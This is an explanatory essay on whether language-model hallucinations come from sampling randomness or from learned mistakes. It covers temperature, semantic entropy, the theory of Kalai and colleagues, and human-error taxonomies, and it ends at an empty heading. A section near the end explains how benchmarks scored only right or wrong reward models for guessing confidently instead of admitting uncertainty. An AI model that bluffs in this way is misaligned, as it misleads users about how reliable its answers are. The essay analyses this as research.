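# Are Language Model Errors Nondeterminism or Mistakes? The Dispute and the Comparison with Human Error

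## How a language model produces an answer, and what counts as an error

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then usually train it further to follow instructions, after which it can answer questions on almost any subject. Some of the answers are false, and people in the field often call a fluent false answer a hallucination. The model can also give different answers on different runs to what the user sees as the same input, a property called nondeterminism. People disagree about whether the false answers are a product of that variation, mistakes in the sense in which people make them, or something else. Much of the dispute depends on how the model produces its words.

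### From scores to an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A rule picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the slightly longer text until the answer is complete. The scores can be any numbers, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. In the form that Grover (2026), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gives, it reads:

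$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w/T}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely, while a temperature above 1 narrows them and shifts probability toward lower-scoring tokens.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and only two tokens are possible, "Canberra" with a score of 2 and "Sydney" with a score of 1. (A real vocabulary is vastly larger, and a name can take several tokens.) At temperature 1, the probability of Canberra is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, which is about 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, and the probability of Sydney is 0.27. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12.

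Sampling means choosing the next token at random according to these probabilities, so at temperature 1 the user sees "Sydney" about one time in four. Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable token. It is also called temperature zero. The formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$, but as $T$ shrinks the probability of the most probable token approaches 1, so the software just chooses that token. With these scores, greedy decoding always gives the right answer.

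Now swap the scores, so that "Sydney" has 2 and "Canberra" has 1.

| Temperature | Right answers when Canberra leads | Right answers when Sydney leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

A lower temperature removes the occasional "Sydney" in the middle column, but in the last column it removes the occasional "Canberra", and at zero the model answers "Sydney" every time. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable answer more likely, whether or not it is true. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about greedy decoding and about beam search, a method that tracks several candidate texts and prefers the most probable. Both can entrench a falsehood when the most probable text is false. One error can also lead to others, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores. After "Sydney",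 a sentence explaining why Sydney is the capital becomes a natural continuation.

We therefore shouldn't expect a lower temperature to reduce errors in general, and in Grover's tests it mostly didn't. Grover gave three small models 240 arithmetic problems, once with greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures. Mixtral-8x7B, the best of the three, got 30.4% right with greedy decoding and 30.3% at temperature 1. Qwen2.5-3B went from 11.7% to 12.1%. Only OLMoE-7B, which had no instruction training, got worse with more randomness, falling from 5.8% to 3.8%. These models are weak by current standards, and the flat averages have two possible explanations. Gains on some problems may cancel losses on others, as in the two columns above, or the probabilities may be so lopsided that the temperature rarely changes an answer. Grover measured how much total accuracy varied between runs,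 not whether each problem got the same answer every time, so the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

*HalluHard* (2026), which tests for false claims in multi-turn conversations, also varied the temperature and found a negligible effect on the rate of false claims. *HACK* (2025) studies wrong answers that models give with high certainty, measured by how much repeated samples agree in meaning. Mistral models gave more of these answers at temperature 0.5 than at 1. This is partly because a lower temperature makes any set of samples agree more, but it is also what one would expect from the last column of the table.

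Many users can no longer choose the temperature. *HalluHard* could not set it on the GPT models it tested. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advised developers to leave it at 1.0, warning that lower values might cause looping or worse reasoning. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, Google ignores the setting and plans to reject requests that contain it. Claude Opus 5 already returns an error if a developer asks for anything but the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

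By default, Claude Opus 5 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which complicates the Canberra example. The model then reaches the word "Canberra" after a long series of choices, and the word's probability depends on what the reasoning contained. The chance of a right answer becomes an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced. The final step can therefore look almost certain even when the reasoning before it involved a good deal of chance.

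### Four things that come apart

A model that picks at random is not necessarily uncertain, an uncertain model does not necessarily give varying answers, and an answer that varies is not necessarily wrong.

The decoding step can draw a word at random every time and still produce almost no variation in the answer. If Canberra had a score of 12 and Sydney a score of 1, the software would still draw at random at temperature 1, but "Sydney" would come up about once in 60,000 tries.

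Model uncertainty is the spread of probability over several answers inside the model, and it exists whether or not anyone samples. With scores of 2 and 1, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 73% and 27%, but greedy decoding hides this split from the user. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured uncertainty without sampling. It put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models under greedy decoding, each pair made up of a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions, and recorded the average probability of the tokens in each answer. The base version of Mistral-7B gave 97 wrong answers with an average of 0.95 or more, while the instruction-trained version gave 1,366. So a model can show very little uncertainty and still be wrong, and in Mistral-7B the extra training made this far more common. The average can hide uncertainty about a single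 token, however. An answer with nine tokens at probability 1 and one at 0.6 still averages 0.95, and the less certain token may be the one that determines whether the answer is right.

Run-to-run variation is the difference a user sees between answers to the same request, whatever the cause. Sampling is the obvious cause but not the only one, since a server can return different answers even at temperature zero.

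An answer is an error when it doesn't match the truth. Repeating the question can't establish that on its own, because someone has to know independently that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Panko (2008) argues more generally, in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, that calling a result an error requires an external standard, and that not every task has a good one.

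Both deterministic and nondeterministic systems can therefore give right or wrong answers. A converter that multiplies miles by 1.5 to get kilometres is deterministic, but it gives the wrong distance for every journey. A model asked to name any Australian city may answer Perth, then Hobart, then Darwin, all of which are correct. With the swapped scores, the model gives the same wrong answer to the capital question every time at temperature zero, while at temperature 1 its answers vary but are mostly wrong.

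A stable error is a wrong answer that comes back on all or nearly all runs of the same question. An unstable error appears on some runs, while other runs give the right answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for a similar distinction in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the model's greedy answer, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and used a second language model to judge whether the answers meant the same thing. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers agreed, and an inconsistent error if they didn't. The inconsistent category is slightly wider than "unstable" because it includes cases where the answers differ but are all wrong. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

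An error's stability depends on the settings as well as the model. If "Sydney" leads by one point, the error is stable at temperature 0 and unstable at temperature 1 in the same model. The test by Tan and colleagues would usually class this error as inconsistent, because at temperature 0.5 "Sydney" has a probability of 0.88, and the chance of drawing it 15 times in a row is about 15%. A wrong answer needs a probability higher than 0.88 to be regularly classed as self-consistent. Huang and colleagues took the confident errors of their instruction-trained models and drew ten new answers to each question at temperature 0.7. The same false name kept coming back in 68.4% of cases.

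### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists classify human errors differently, by what the person was trying to do. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 reported incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as "the performance of an action that was not what was intended". In his example, a driver plans to go to the fish store, but the route is almost the same as his much more familiar route home. At the junction where the routes diverge, he turns towards home out of habit and arrives there without any fish, having failed to carry out a sound plan.

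In another of Norman's examples, a man stares into the refrigerator and wonders why he is there, because he has forgotten what he intended to do. Norman classified this as a slip in his 1981 paper, but James Reason put it in a separate category, the lapse, in which a person forgets a correct plan. Reason published his scheme in *Human Error* (1990), and Panko traces it back to Norman's work.

A mistake, in this vocabulary, is a wrong plan that the person carries out correctly, such as driving to the fish store on a day when it is closed. Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives a more serious example, in which a junior doctor doesn't adjust a drug dose for a patient with kidney disease because he or she doesn't know the disease requires it. Mistakes are harder to catch than slips because the person has done what he or she meant to do, whereas a driver who sets out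 for the fish store and ends up at home notices the slip at once.

Three people could fail the question about Australia in these three ways. One knows the answer but has been talking about Sydney all morning and says "Sydney". Another knows it but can't recall the name. A third believes that Sydney is the capital and says so. Norman recorded a real case of the first kind, in which a speaker recommended Lick Observatory for seeing the stars and at once asked, "Why did I say that?" The speaker had meant Palomar and had even pictured it. The speaker had lived for years at Stanford, near Lick, and Norman attributed the slip to the strong association between that name and the idea of an observatory. The slip resembles a language model giving a high score to a familiar wrong word, except that the speaker could report which observatory he or she had meant.

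The scheme presupposes an intention. In his chapter, Reason first asks whether there was a prior intention to act. If there was none, he classes the event as an involuntary action, not an error. Norman takes intentions as given and does not cover faulty goals and decisions. The softmax formula contains scores and a temperature but no term for an intended answer. If the model outputs "Sydney" when "Canberra" was more probable, calling the output a slip requires treating "Canberra" as the intended answer, and that claim about the model needs its own argument.

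A second difficulty is that Reason's working definition of error covers only plans that fail "without the intervention of some chance agency" (quoted in *Error Messages*, Darby's 2014 review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*). A pedestrian struck by falling space debris has failed to cross the road but has made no error. Similarly, a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree and onto the green has not played a correct shot. If a random draw counts as a chance agency, then an unlucky "Sydney" is not an error on this definition, and the model gets no credit for the lucky "Canberra" in the swapped example. But the debris was external and beyond the pedestrian's control, whereas the draw is a step that developers deliberately included in the system's own procedure. The definition does not settle whether such a draw counts as a chance agency.

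Panko takes a looser definition from the human error researchers Senders and Moray that avoids both problems. They count an action as an error if it breaks a set of rules or an outside observer does not want it. "Sydney" is an error by that standard no matter who or what produced it, and everyone in the dispute over language models can accept that. They mostly use "mistake" in its everyday sense rather than Reason's, but they disagree about what kind of thing the error is.

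The first view is that a model's wrong answers come from the randomness in how it produces text, so it may well answer the same question correctly the next time. The second is that they are ordinary mistakes, like those of a person who has misremembered something, never learned it, or knows it and still gets it wrong. The third is that they are neither, because many of them recur across runs and because calling them mistakes implies that the model has knowledge or intentions that it may not have.

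## The view that the errors are nondeterminism

Software engineers have a practical reason to distrust nondeterminism, because most of their methods for finding faults assume that a program behaves the same way each time it runs on the same input. This lets an engineer reproduce a fault and change one thing at a time until it goes away. When a program is nondeterministic, it is also harder to tell whether a repair has worked. A fault that appears on one run in twenty has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs, even if nobody has fixed it.

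Nondeterminism also makes tests less valuable. The blog post *Non-deterministic Compilers?* describes a case in which engineers build safety-critical software, test it without finding a problem, and later rebuild it from the same code, possibly with a different result. Nondeterminism makes certification harder too. Established aviation standards such as DO-178C assume deterministic behaviour, and the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has noted that makers of generative AI products may intend them to give "variable outputs for the same inputs".

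DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (August 2026) reported that the agency doubted whether its methods for software with fixed outputs would suit generative AI devices. The article covered the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a preliminary discussion paper rather than draft guidance. One idea in the paper is a kind of board exam followed by a trial in practice, possibly with the typical clinician as the standard of comparison. Such an exam would measure how often a device is right, not whether it gives the same answer each time.

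Martin Fowler, chief scientist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, has applied the engineers' argument to language models. In a 2025 essay quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, he writes that a Fortran function had the same bugs every time he compiled it, whereas a programmer can't store a prompt and expect it to work the same way later. In an interview for The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AI will change software engineering*, he compares working with language models to structural engineering, where designers add a margin because they can't know exactly how strong the wood or concrete will be. He thinks programmers need similar tolerances for nondeterminism, and expects "noticeable crashes" because some people have worked without them.

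This is a good argument for being careful with a tool that varies, but it doesn't show that the variation causes the errors. Fowler's Fortran function had bugs too. And as duncan.dev points out, the nondeterminism ends once developers save the code that a model writes. Any bug in the saved code is then as repeatable as one that a person wrote.

### An early experiment on grading

Education researchers Mishra, Warr and colleagues found this variability in 2024 while looking for racial bias. They had ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 score student writing out of 100, and systematically changed details such as the description of the student, the difficulty of the essay and the order of the prompt. About two thirds of the variation in scores remained unexplained, although the researchers had expected these changes to explain most of it. Scores moved at random by about 6 points on average.

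If the graders had been human, the researchers would have attributed this to mood, background knowledge or whether someone had eaten breakfast. They found no equivalent in the model, so they attributed it to internal "noise" in how the model generates text. They also quote Robert Brems of the Arizona State University police, who gave the same data about 25 times to a GPT trained on the Clery Act, a US law on campus crime reporting. It suggested a public advisory only some of the time, and once recommended one for a crime that had never happened.

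The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence of randomness than it looks. It measures whatever the statistical model failed to capture, which may include systematic effects, such as a description of a student that matters for one essay and not another. Repeating an identical request, as Brems did, tests for randomness more directly. Even then, a score that changes by 6 points isn't necessarily wrong by 6 points. The same experiment also found that the two models, taken together, gave significantly higher scores when the prompt described the student as Black or White than when it said Hispanic or gave no race. Averaging many runs would reduce the noise but not this bias.

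### From a draw to a false answer

Varying answers alone don't show what causes an error, so proponents of this view also need to explain how a single run goes wrong. The model that favours "Canberra" still gives "Sydney" a probability of 27%, so on about one run in four it samples "Sydney" and builds the later tokens on it. On another run, the same model with the same prompt would have answered correctly. Only the draw differs between the two runs, so on this view the draw caused the error.

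In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for the exact token at which a model's likely final answer changes. At each token of a complete GPT-3.5 answer, they substituted the likely alternatives and had the model finish the text many times, to estimate how the probability of each final answer changed as the text grew. For one question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, when the outcomes shifted abruptly to a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

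One token can therefore decide whether an answer is right, much as the argument says. But the original text in this example came from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each position. Random sampling would have given the model a chance to avoid the token that led to the error. The example shows that the model was close to answering differently, which can happen whether tokens are chosen by chance or by a fixed rule.

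Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied the later step, in which one false claim leads to another. In long answers from the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported, by a ratio that rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the one with 8 billion parameters. Hard topics could produce the same pattern by making every claim more likely to be unsupported, but the pattern persisted when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

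Chakrabarti then intervened in the choice of tokens. A stronger model scored the candidates at each step. Where the two models diverged enough, the software lowered the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was far from its average, while keeping that average fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Chakrabarti concludes that such errors come from how a model commits to one of the candidates, not from gaps in its knowledge. However, the adjustment relies on the stronger model's probabilities, so it may also bring in knowledge that the weaker model lacks, and the result doesn't prove that the draw is to blame.

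### Asking again

If chance caused an error, asking again may produce a correct answer. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, Fowler (2025) recommends that people always consider asking a model the same question more than once, and at least three times if the answer is a number, to see how much the answers vary. He bases this advice on his former colleague Rebecca Parsons's idea that everything a language model produces is a hallucination, and people find some of them useful.

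Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a whole system on repetition. They blame the "inherent nondeterminism" of drawing language from a probability distribution, and treat it as engineers treat noise on a telephone line, as something to correct. Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong one spoils the solution. The system handed each move to a fresh call to the model and kept asking until one answer led every other by $k$ votes. If the model gives the right move with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

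$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If a move must lead by four votes to be accepted, then by the formula about one move in 96 million is wrong, and the model solves the whole puzzle without an error about 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues did complete it without an error.

Voting works only when the right answer is likely to come up and no wrong answer is more likely. If "Sydney" leads with 73%, then by the same formula voting reduces the chance of "Canberra" from 27% to about 2%. Voting thus has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, which also makes the most likely answer more likely. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded badly formatted answers, partly because separate attempts can share the same error, which voting doesn't correct.

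### Semantic entropy

Asking a model the same question several times can help detect errors even if the most common answer isn't trusted. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known method of this kind in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It is meant to detect confabulations, their term for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". They call an answer arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

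The method first samples several answers to a question. A language model then sorts them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as one. The last step computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the simplest version, with $p_i$ as the share of answers in group $i$, it is

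$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose seven of ten answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney. The entropy is $-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3)$, or about 0.61. If the seven had used two wordings and the calculation had counted these as different answers, the entropy would have been higher even though the meanings were the same.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 Canberra | 0 |
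| 7 Canberra, 3 Sydney | 0.61 |
| 3 Canberra, 7 Sydney | 0.61 |
| 10 different cities | 2.30 |
| 10 Sydney | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same entropy because the formula doesn't account for which answer is true. High entropy is a reason to check the answer or to have the system decline the question. The grouping can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the method raised a false alarm because it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups.

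Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models now well out of date. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that didn't account for meaning. From this they inferred that confabulations were a principal category of error in those models.

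That result supports the view that random sampling causes the errors less than it may seem to. Farquhar and colleagues sampled the ten answers at temperature 1, but the answer they marked right or wrong came from a separate run at 0.1, which leaves little to chance. At that temperature, a city scoring one point below the top choice would come up about once in 22,000 draws. The variation among the ten answers therefore predicted errors that mostly didn't depend on chance. Farquhar and colleagues attribute confabulations to the model's lack of knowledge, which the random draws reveal.

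*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for wrong answers that recur however the question is phrased. It calls an error that disappears when the question is reworded without changing its meaning a "semantic illusion".

### Errors that do not scatter

The last row of the table is the problem for this view, because ten answers of "Sydney" have an entropy of zero, just like ten answers of "Canberra". Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", and later work has found many such cases.

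In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On one set of questions, all ten answers were identical for about 12% of the model's hallucinations. To address this, they trained models to vary their answers more, and found that the answers then differed in meaning mainly when a model was wrong. On the same set of questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.705 to as much as 0.759. More nondeterminism made the errors easier to detect, whereas an engineer looking for an ordinary bug would want less of it.

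Results from newer models are less favourable. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested four models on seven sets of tasks. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose sampled answers all fell into a single group ranged from 39% for ambiguous trivia questions to 99% for financial summaries. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, and on four of the seven sets it was about as good as guessing.

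Some of this may be due to how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues used a numerical measure of similarity with a cut-off, which could merge two summaries that differ in only one name or figure. When they used the similarities without the cut-off, the score for GPT-5.4 on financial summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75, so those answers probably varied more than the 99% suggests. Token probabilities also helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. On six of the seven sets, wrong answers that fell into one group typically had more uncertain tokens than right answers that did, but between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers, depending on the set, looked more certain than the typical right one.

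Tan and colleagues found that, across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores are partly a result of selection, since they chose the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. But a user who looks for errors by checking whether repeated answers vary faces the same problem, because the right answer may not appear even if the model gives it some probability. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 98% and "Canberra" 2%, ten draws will all be "Sydney" about 82% of the time. In the other cases, "Canberra" will usually appear only once, so the correct answer will look like a random error.

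Asking a second model can often reveal an error that fifteen more draws from the first would not. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating a wrong answer.

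## The view that the errors are ordinary mistakes

If a model gives the same wrong answer when sampled fifteen more times, chance is a poor explanation for it. People who call the errors ordinary mistakes look for the cause in what the model has learned, as they would with a person. One of their arguments dates from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in which the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. He thought the claim confused two kinds of error. "Errors of functioning" happen when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed. "Errors of conclusion" happen when a machine types something false, which is possible only if people attach a meaning to its output, and a machine in perfect working order could make one by repeatedly typing "0 = 1".

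Turing's more realistic example is a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases. He expected this method to give false results occasionally. Children make the same kind of mistake. A little earlier, he writes that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Their minds work normally, but they have seen too little of the world. A language model also generalises from examples, so we should expect it to make some false statements even when its hardware and software work as intended.

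Random sampling doesn't count as a malfunction either. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing imagines a digital computer imitating a less exact machine. When asked for the value of π, the computer picks at random from five values between 3.12 and 3.16, with a 55% chance of 3.14. The other 45% of the time its answer is wrong, but it is still following its program. A language model that samples "Sydney" by chance makes an error of conclusion in the same way. Turing's distinction therefore shows that a false answer need not mean a broken machine, but it leaves open whether chance or faulty learning produced the answer. The machine that types "0 = 1" has not misremembered anything, so an error of conclusion doesn't have to resemble a human mistake.

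### The compiler comparison

Programmers have a version of this dispute when they compare language models to compilers, which translate human-written code into processor instructions. Enthusiasts for AI-written code point out that nobody reviews a compiler's output and ask why anyone should review a model's. Sceptics usually reply that compilers are deterministic and language models aren't. In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Isaac Vando agrees that models are not like compilers but thinks the sceptics give the wrong reason.

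Vando first imagines a nondeterministic compiler that randomly assigns values to registers, the small storage slots where a processor keeps the values it is working on. Compiling the same code twice would almost certainly produce two different files, but both would do what the programmer wanted, so the compiler would be as useful as a deterministic one.

Then Vando makes a language model deterministic by setting the temperature to zero or by fixing the random seed. In a small demonstration, a script run twice asked Llama 3.1 8B for a one-sentence story about a broken robot. With either method, the second run repeated the first run's story word for word, while an ordinary request gave a new story each time. Vando concedes that neither method is guaranteed to work, since other parts of the computation can also introduce variation. But Vando thinks a programmer who used a deterministic model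 to write code would still run into all the usual problems.

Vando's own explanation is that "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't." The semantics of a language are the rules for what each piece of code does. Java's rules fill an 892-page specification, and if a program behaves differently from what they require, the Java tools have a bug that someone can fix. A prompt has no such rules, so when a model writes the wrong program, there may be nothing in the tools to repair, and the user can learn what the program does only by reading or testing it.

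This shows that removing nondeterminism isn't enough to make a model trustworthy. Vando goes further and calls determinism "completely irrelevant", but the argument doesn't establish that. Choosing registers at random does no harm because the choice doesn't affect anything the user cares about, whereas random variation in a language model can change the answer. If "Canberra" has a probability of 73%, moving from temperature 1 to 0 raises the share of right answers from 73% to 100%.

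Even the imaginary compiler would bring back the engineers' debugging problem. A faulty C program may read a variable before giving it a value and pick up whatever a register contains. If the compiler chose registers at random, the program could fail in one build and work in the next. Reproducibility also helps auditors. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of a model's output, and an auditor wants to know whether the applicant's age made a difference. If the model is deterministic, the auditor can change the age, run the model once more and see whether the decision changes. Otherwise, the auditor has to run both versions many times and compare the refusal rates. Determinism makes the refusal easier to investigate, but it doesn't make it correct.

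The point about specifications also fits some errors better than others. A request for "a nice booking page" is vague enough that two people could disagree about whether the model had fulfilled it. But "Sydney" is the wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" even without a specification. The lack of a specification explains why nobody can guarantee the model's output, but it doesn't explain why this answer is wrong.

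Vando considers giving prompts precise rules, but thinks this would return users to something like programming. They would also still need a separate tool, perhaps the proof checker Lean, to confirm that the output followed the rules. People already use Lean this way in mathematics. A model can make any number of random attempts at a proof, because Lean rejects the ones that fail. But someone still has to translate the theorem into Lean correctly. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people translated by hand and then reviewed. Later AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the translations.

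### Facts the model had no way to learn

Vando calls the errors mistakes but doesn't explain how a model comes to make them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model apparently didn't have the information, so another attempt would almost certainly have been wrong too. A user would probably be wrong to blame nondeterminism just because the answers varied.

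Kalai and colleagues begin with the base model, which has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training. They compare two tasks, producing statements and sorting statements into valid and invalid. In the sorting test, half of the examples are valid statements and half are errors picked at random. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. The central result is

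$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The model produces errors at least about twice as often as it would sort statements wrongly. The first correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, so it is tiny when possible errors far outnumber valid statements. The other, $\delta$, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

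The factor of two arises because errors make up half the sorting test. If an error passes as valid, the model gives it a probability above the threshold of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, while the test picks it with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$. If a valid statement fails, its probability is below the threshold. When $\delta$ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. The few valid statements there can account for only a little of that probability, so most of it must fall on errors.

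If a model has no information about a person's birthday, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as wrong, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test cases, so the model misclassifies half of them. Doubling that rate and subtracting 1/364 gives 99.7%, which is also how often a guess at the birthday is wrong.

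To estimate how many such facts there are, Kalai and colleagues use another of Turing's ideas, that the items appearing only once in a sample can be used to estimate how much the sample left out. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the list, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

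The exact theorem subtracts further corrections, which matter when there is little data. Before subtracting $\delta$, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls from 20% to about 8% with a million training examples, and to about 19% with a billion. The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the text helps to predict them, as with birthdays. Most capitals aren't rare facts, and some birthdays aren't either. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it comes up so often.

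On this view, other errors have other causes. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3, although the instruction to count was clear. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word out and found one D. A model can also repeat falsehoods from its training text, much as a person repeats something false from a book.

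All this makes many errors look like ordinary failures of learning, but it doesn't exclude chance. The error rate in the theorem is the probability that an answer sampled from the model's distribution at temperature 1 is wrong. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on one answer, so $\delta$ can be large and the theorem may guarantee nothing. Greedy decoding hardly helps with the unknown birthday, since the model has no good answer to choose, but a model that gives "Canberra" 73% would then answer "Canberra" every time.

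Rare facts also do not explain wrong answers that recur every time the question is asked. A model with no information about a birthday should scatter its guesses over the year. If it gives the same wrong date sixteen times in a row, something has made that date much more probable than the others. The cause could be a falsehood in the training text, an association with someone of a similar name, or the later training.

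*Innovation* (2026) also notes that the earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds, has no independent notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training documents. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would therefore count as a hallucination, while a false statement in Wikipedia would count as a fact. The 2025 paper lets whoever applies the theorem decide which statements are errors, and assumes that the training text contains none of them. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher with real text, which contains errors.

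### Guessing as in an exam

A model without reliable information about a person's birthday could answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinations entirely by giving that reply to any question the database and calculator can't answer. They blame the persistence of false answers partly on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing beats "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. Students also guess under this marking scheme.

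Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's chance of being right, $p$, is greater than the threshold, $t$. "I don't know" always scores 0, so the model should answer only in that case.

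| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty of 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty of 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.46 | −1.70 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They therefore think adding more tests for hallucination would do little good while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive either, because a guess can still raise the score whenever the search fails.

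The calculation shows which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much of a model's guessing comes from them, since Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under the two marking schemes and compare the results. Some evidence suggests that later training can make models overconfident. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 show that its confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, instruction training multiplied Mistral-7B's confident wrong answers by 14. But both comparisons measure the effect of the training as a whole, and rewards for guessing may be only part of that training.

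The comparison with students is also loose. A student who bluffs usually knows it, but a model can behave the same way without anything that corresponds to that awareness. It is enough that training made confident answers more likely because they scored better.

### A sign error in October 2026

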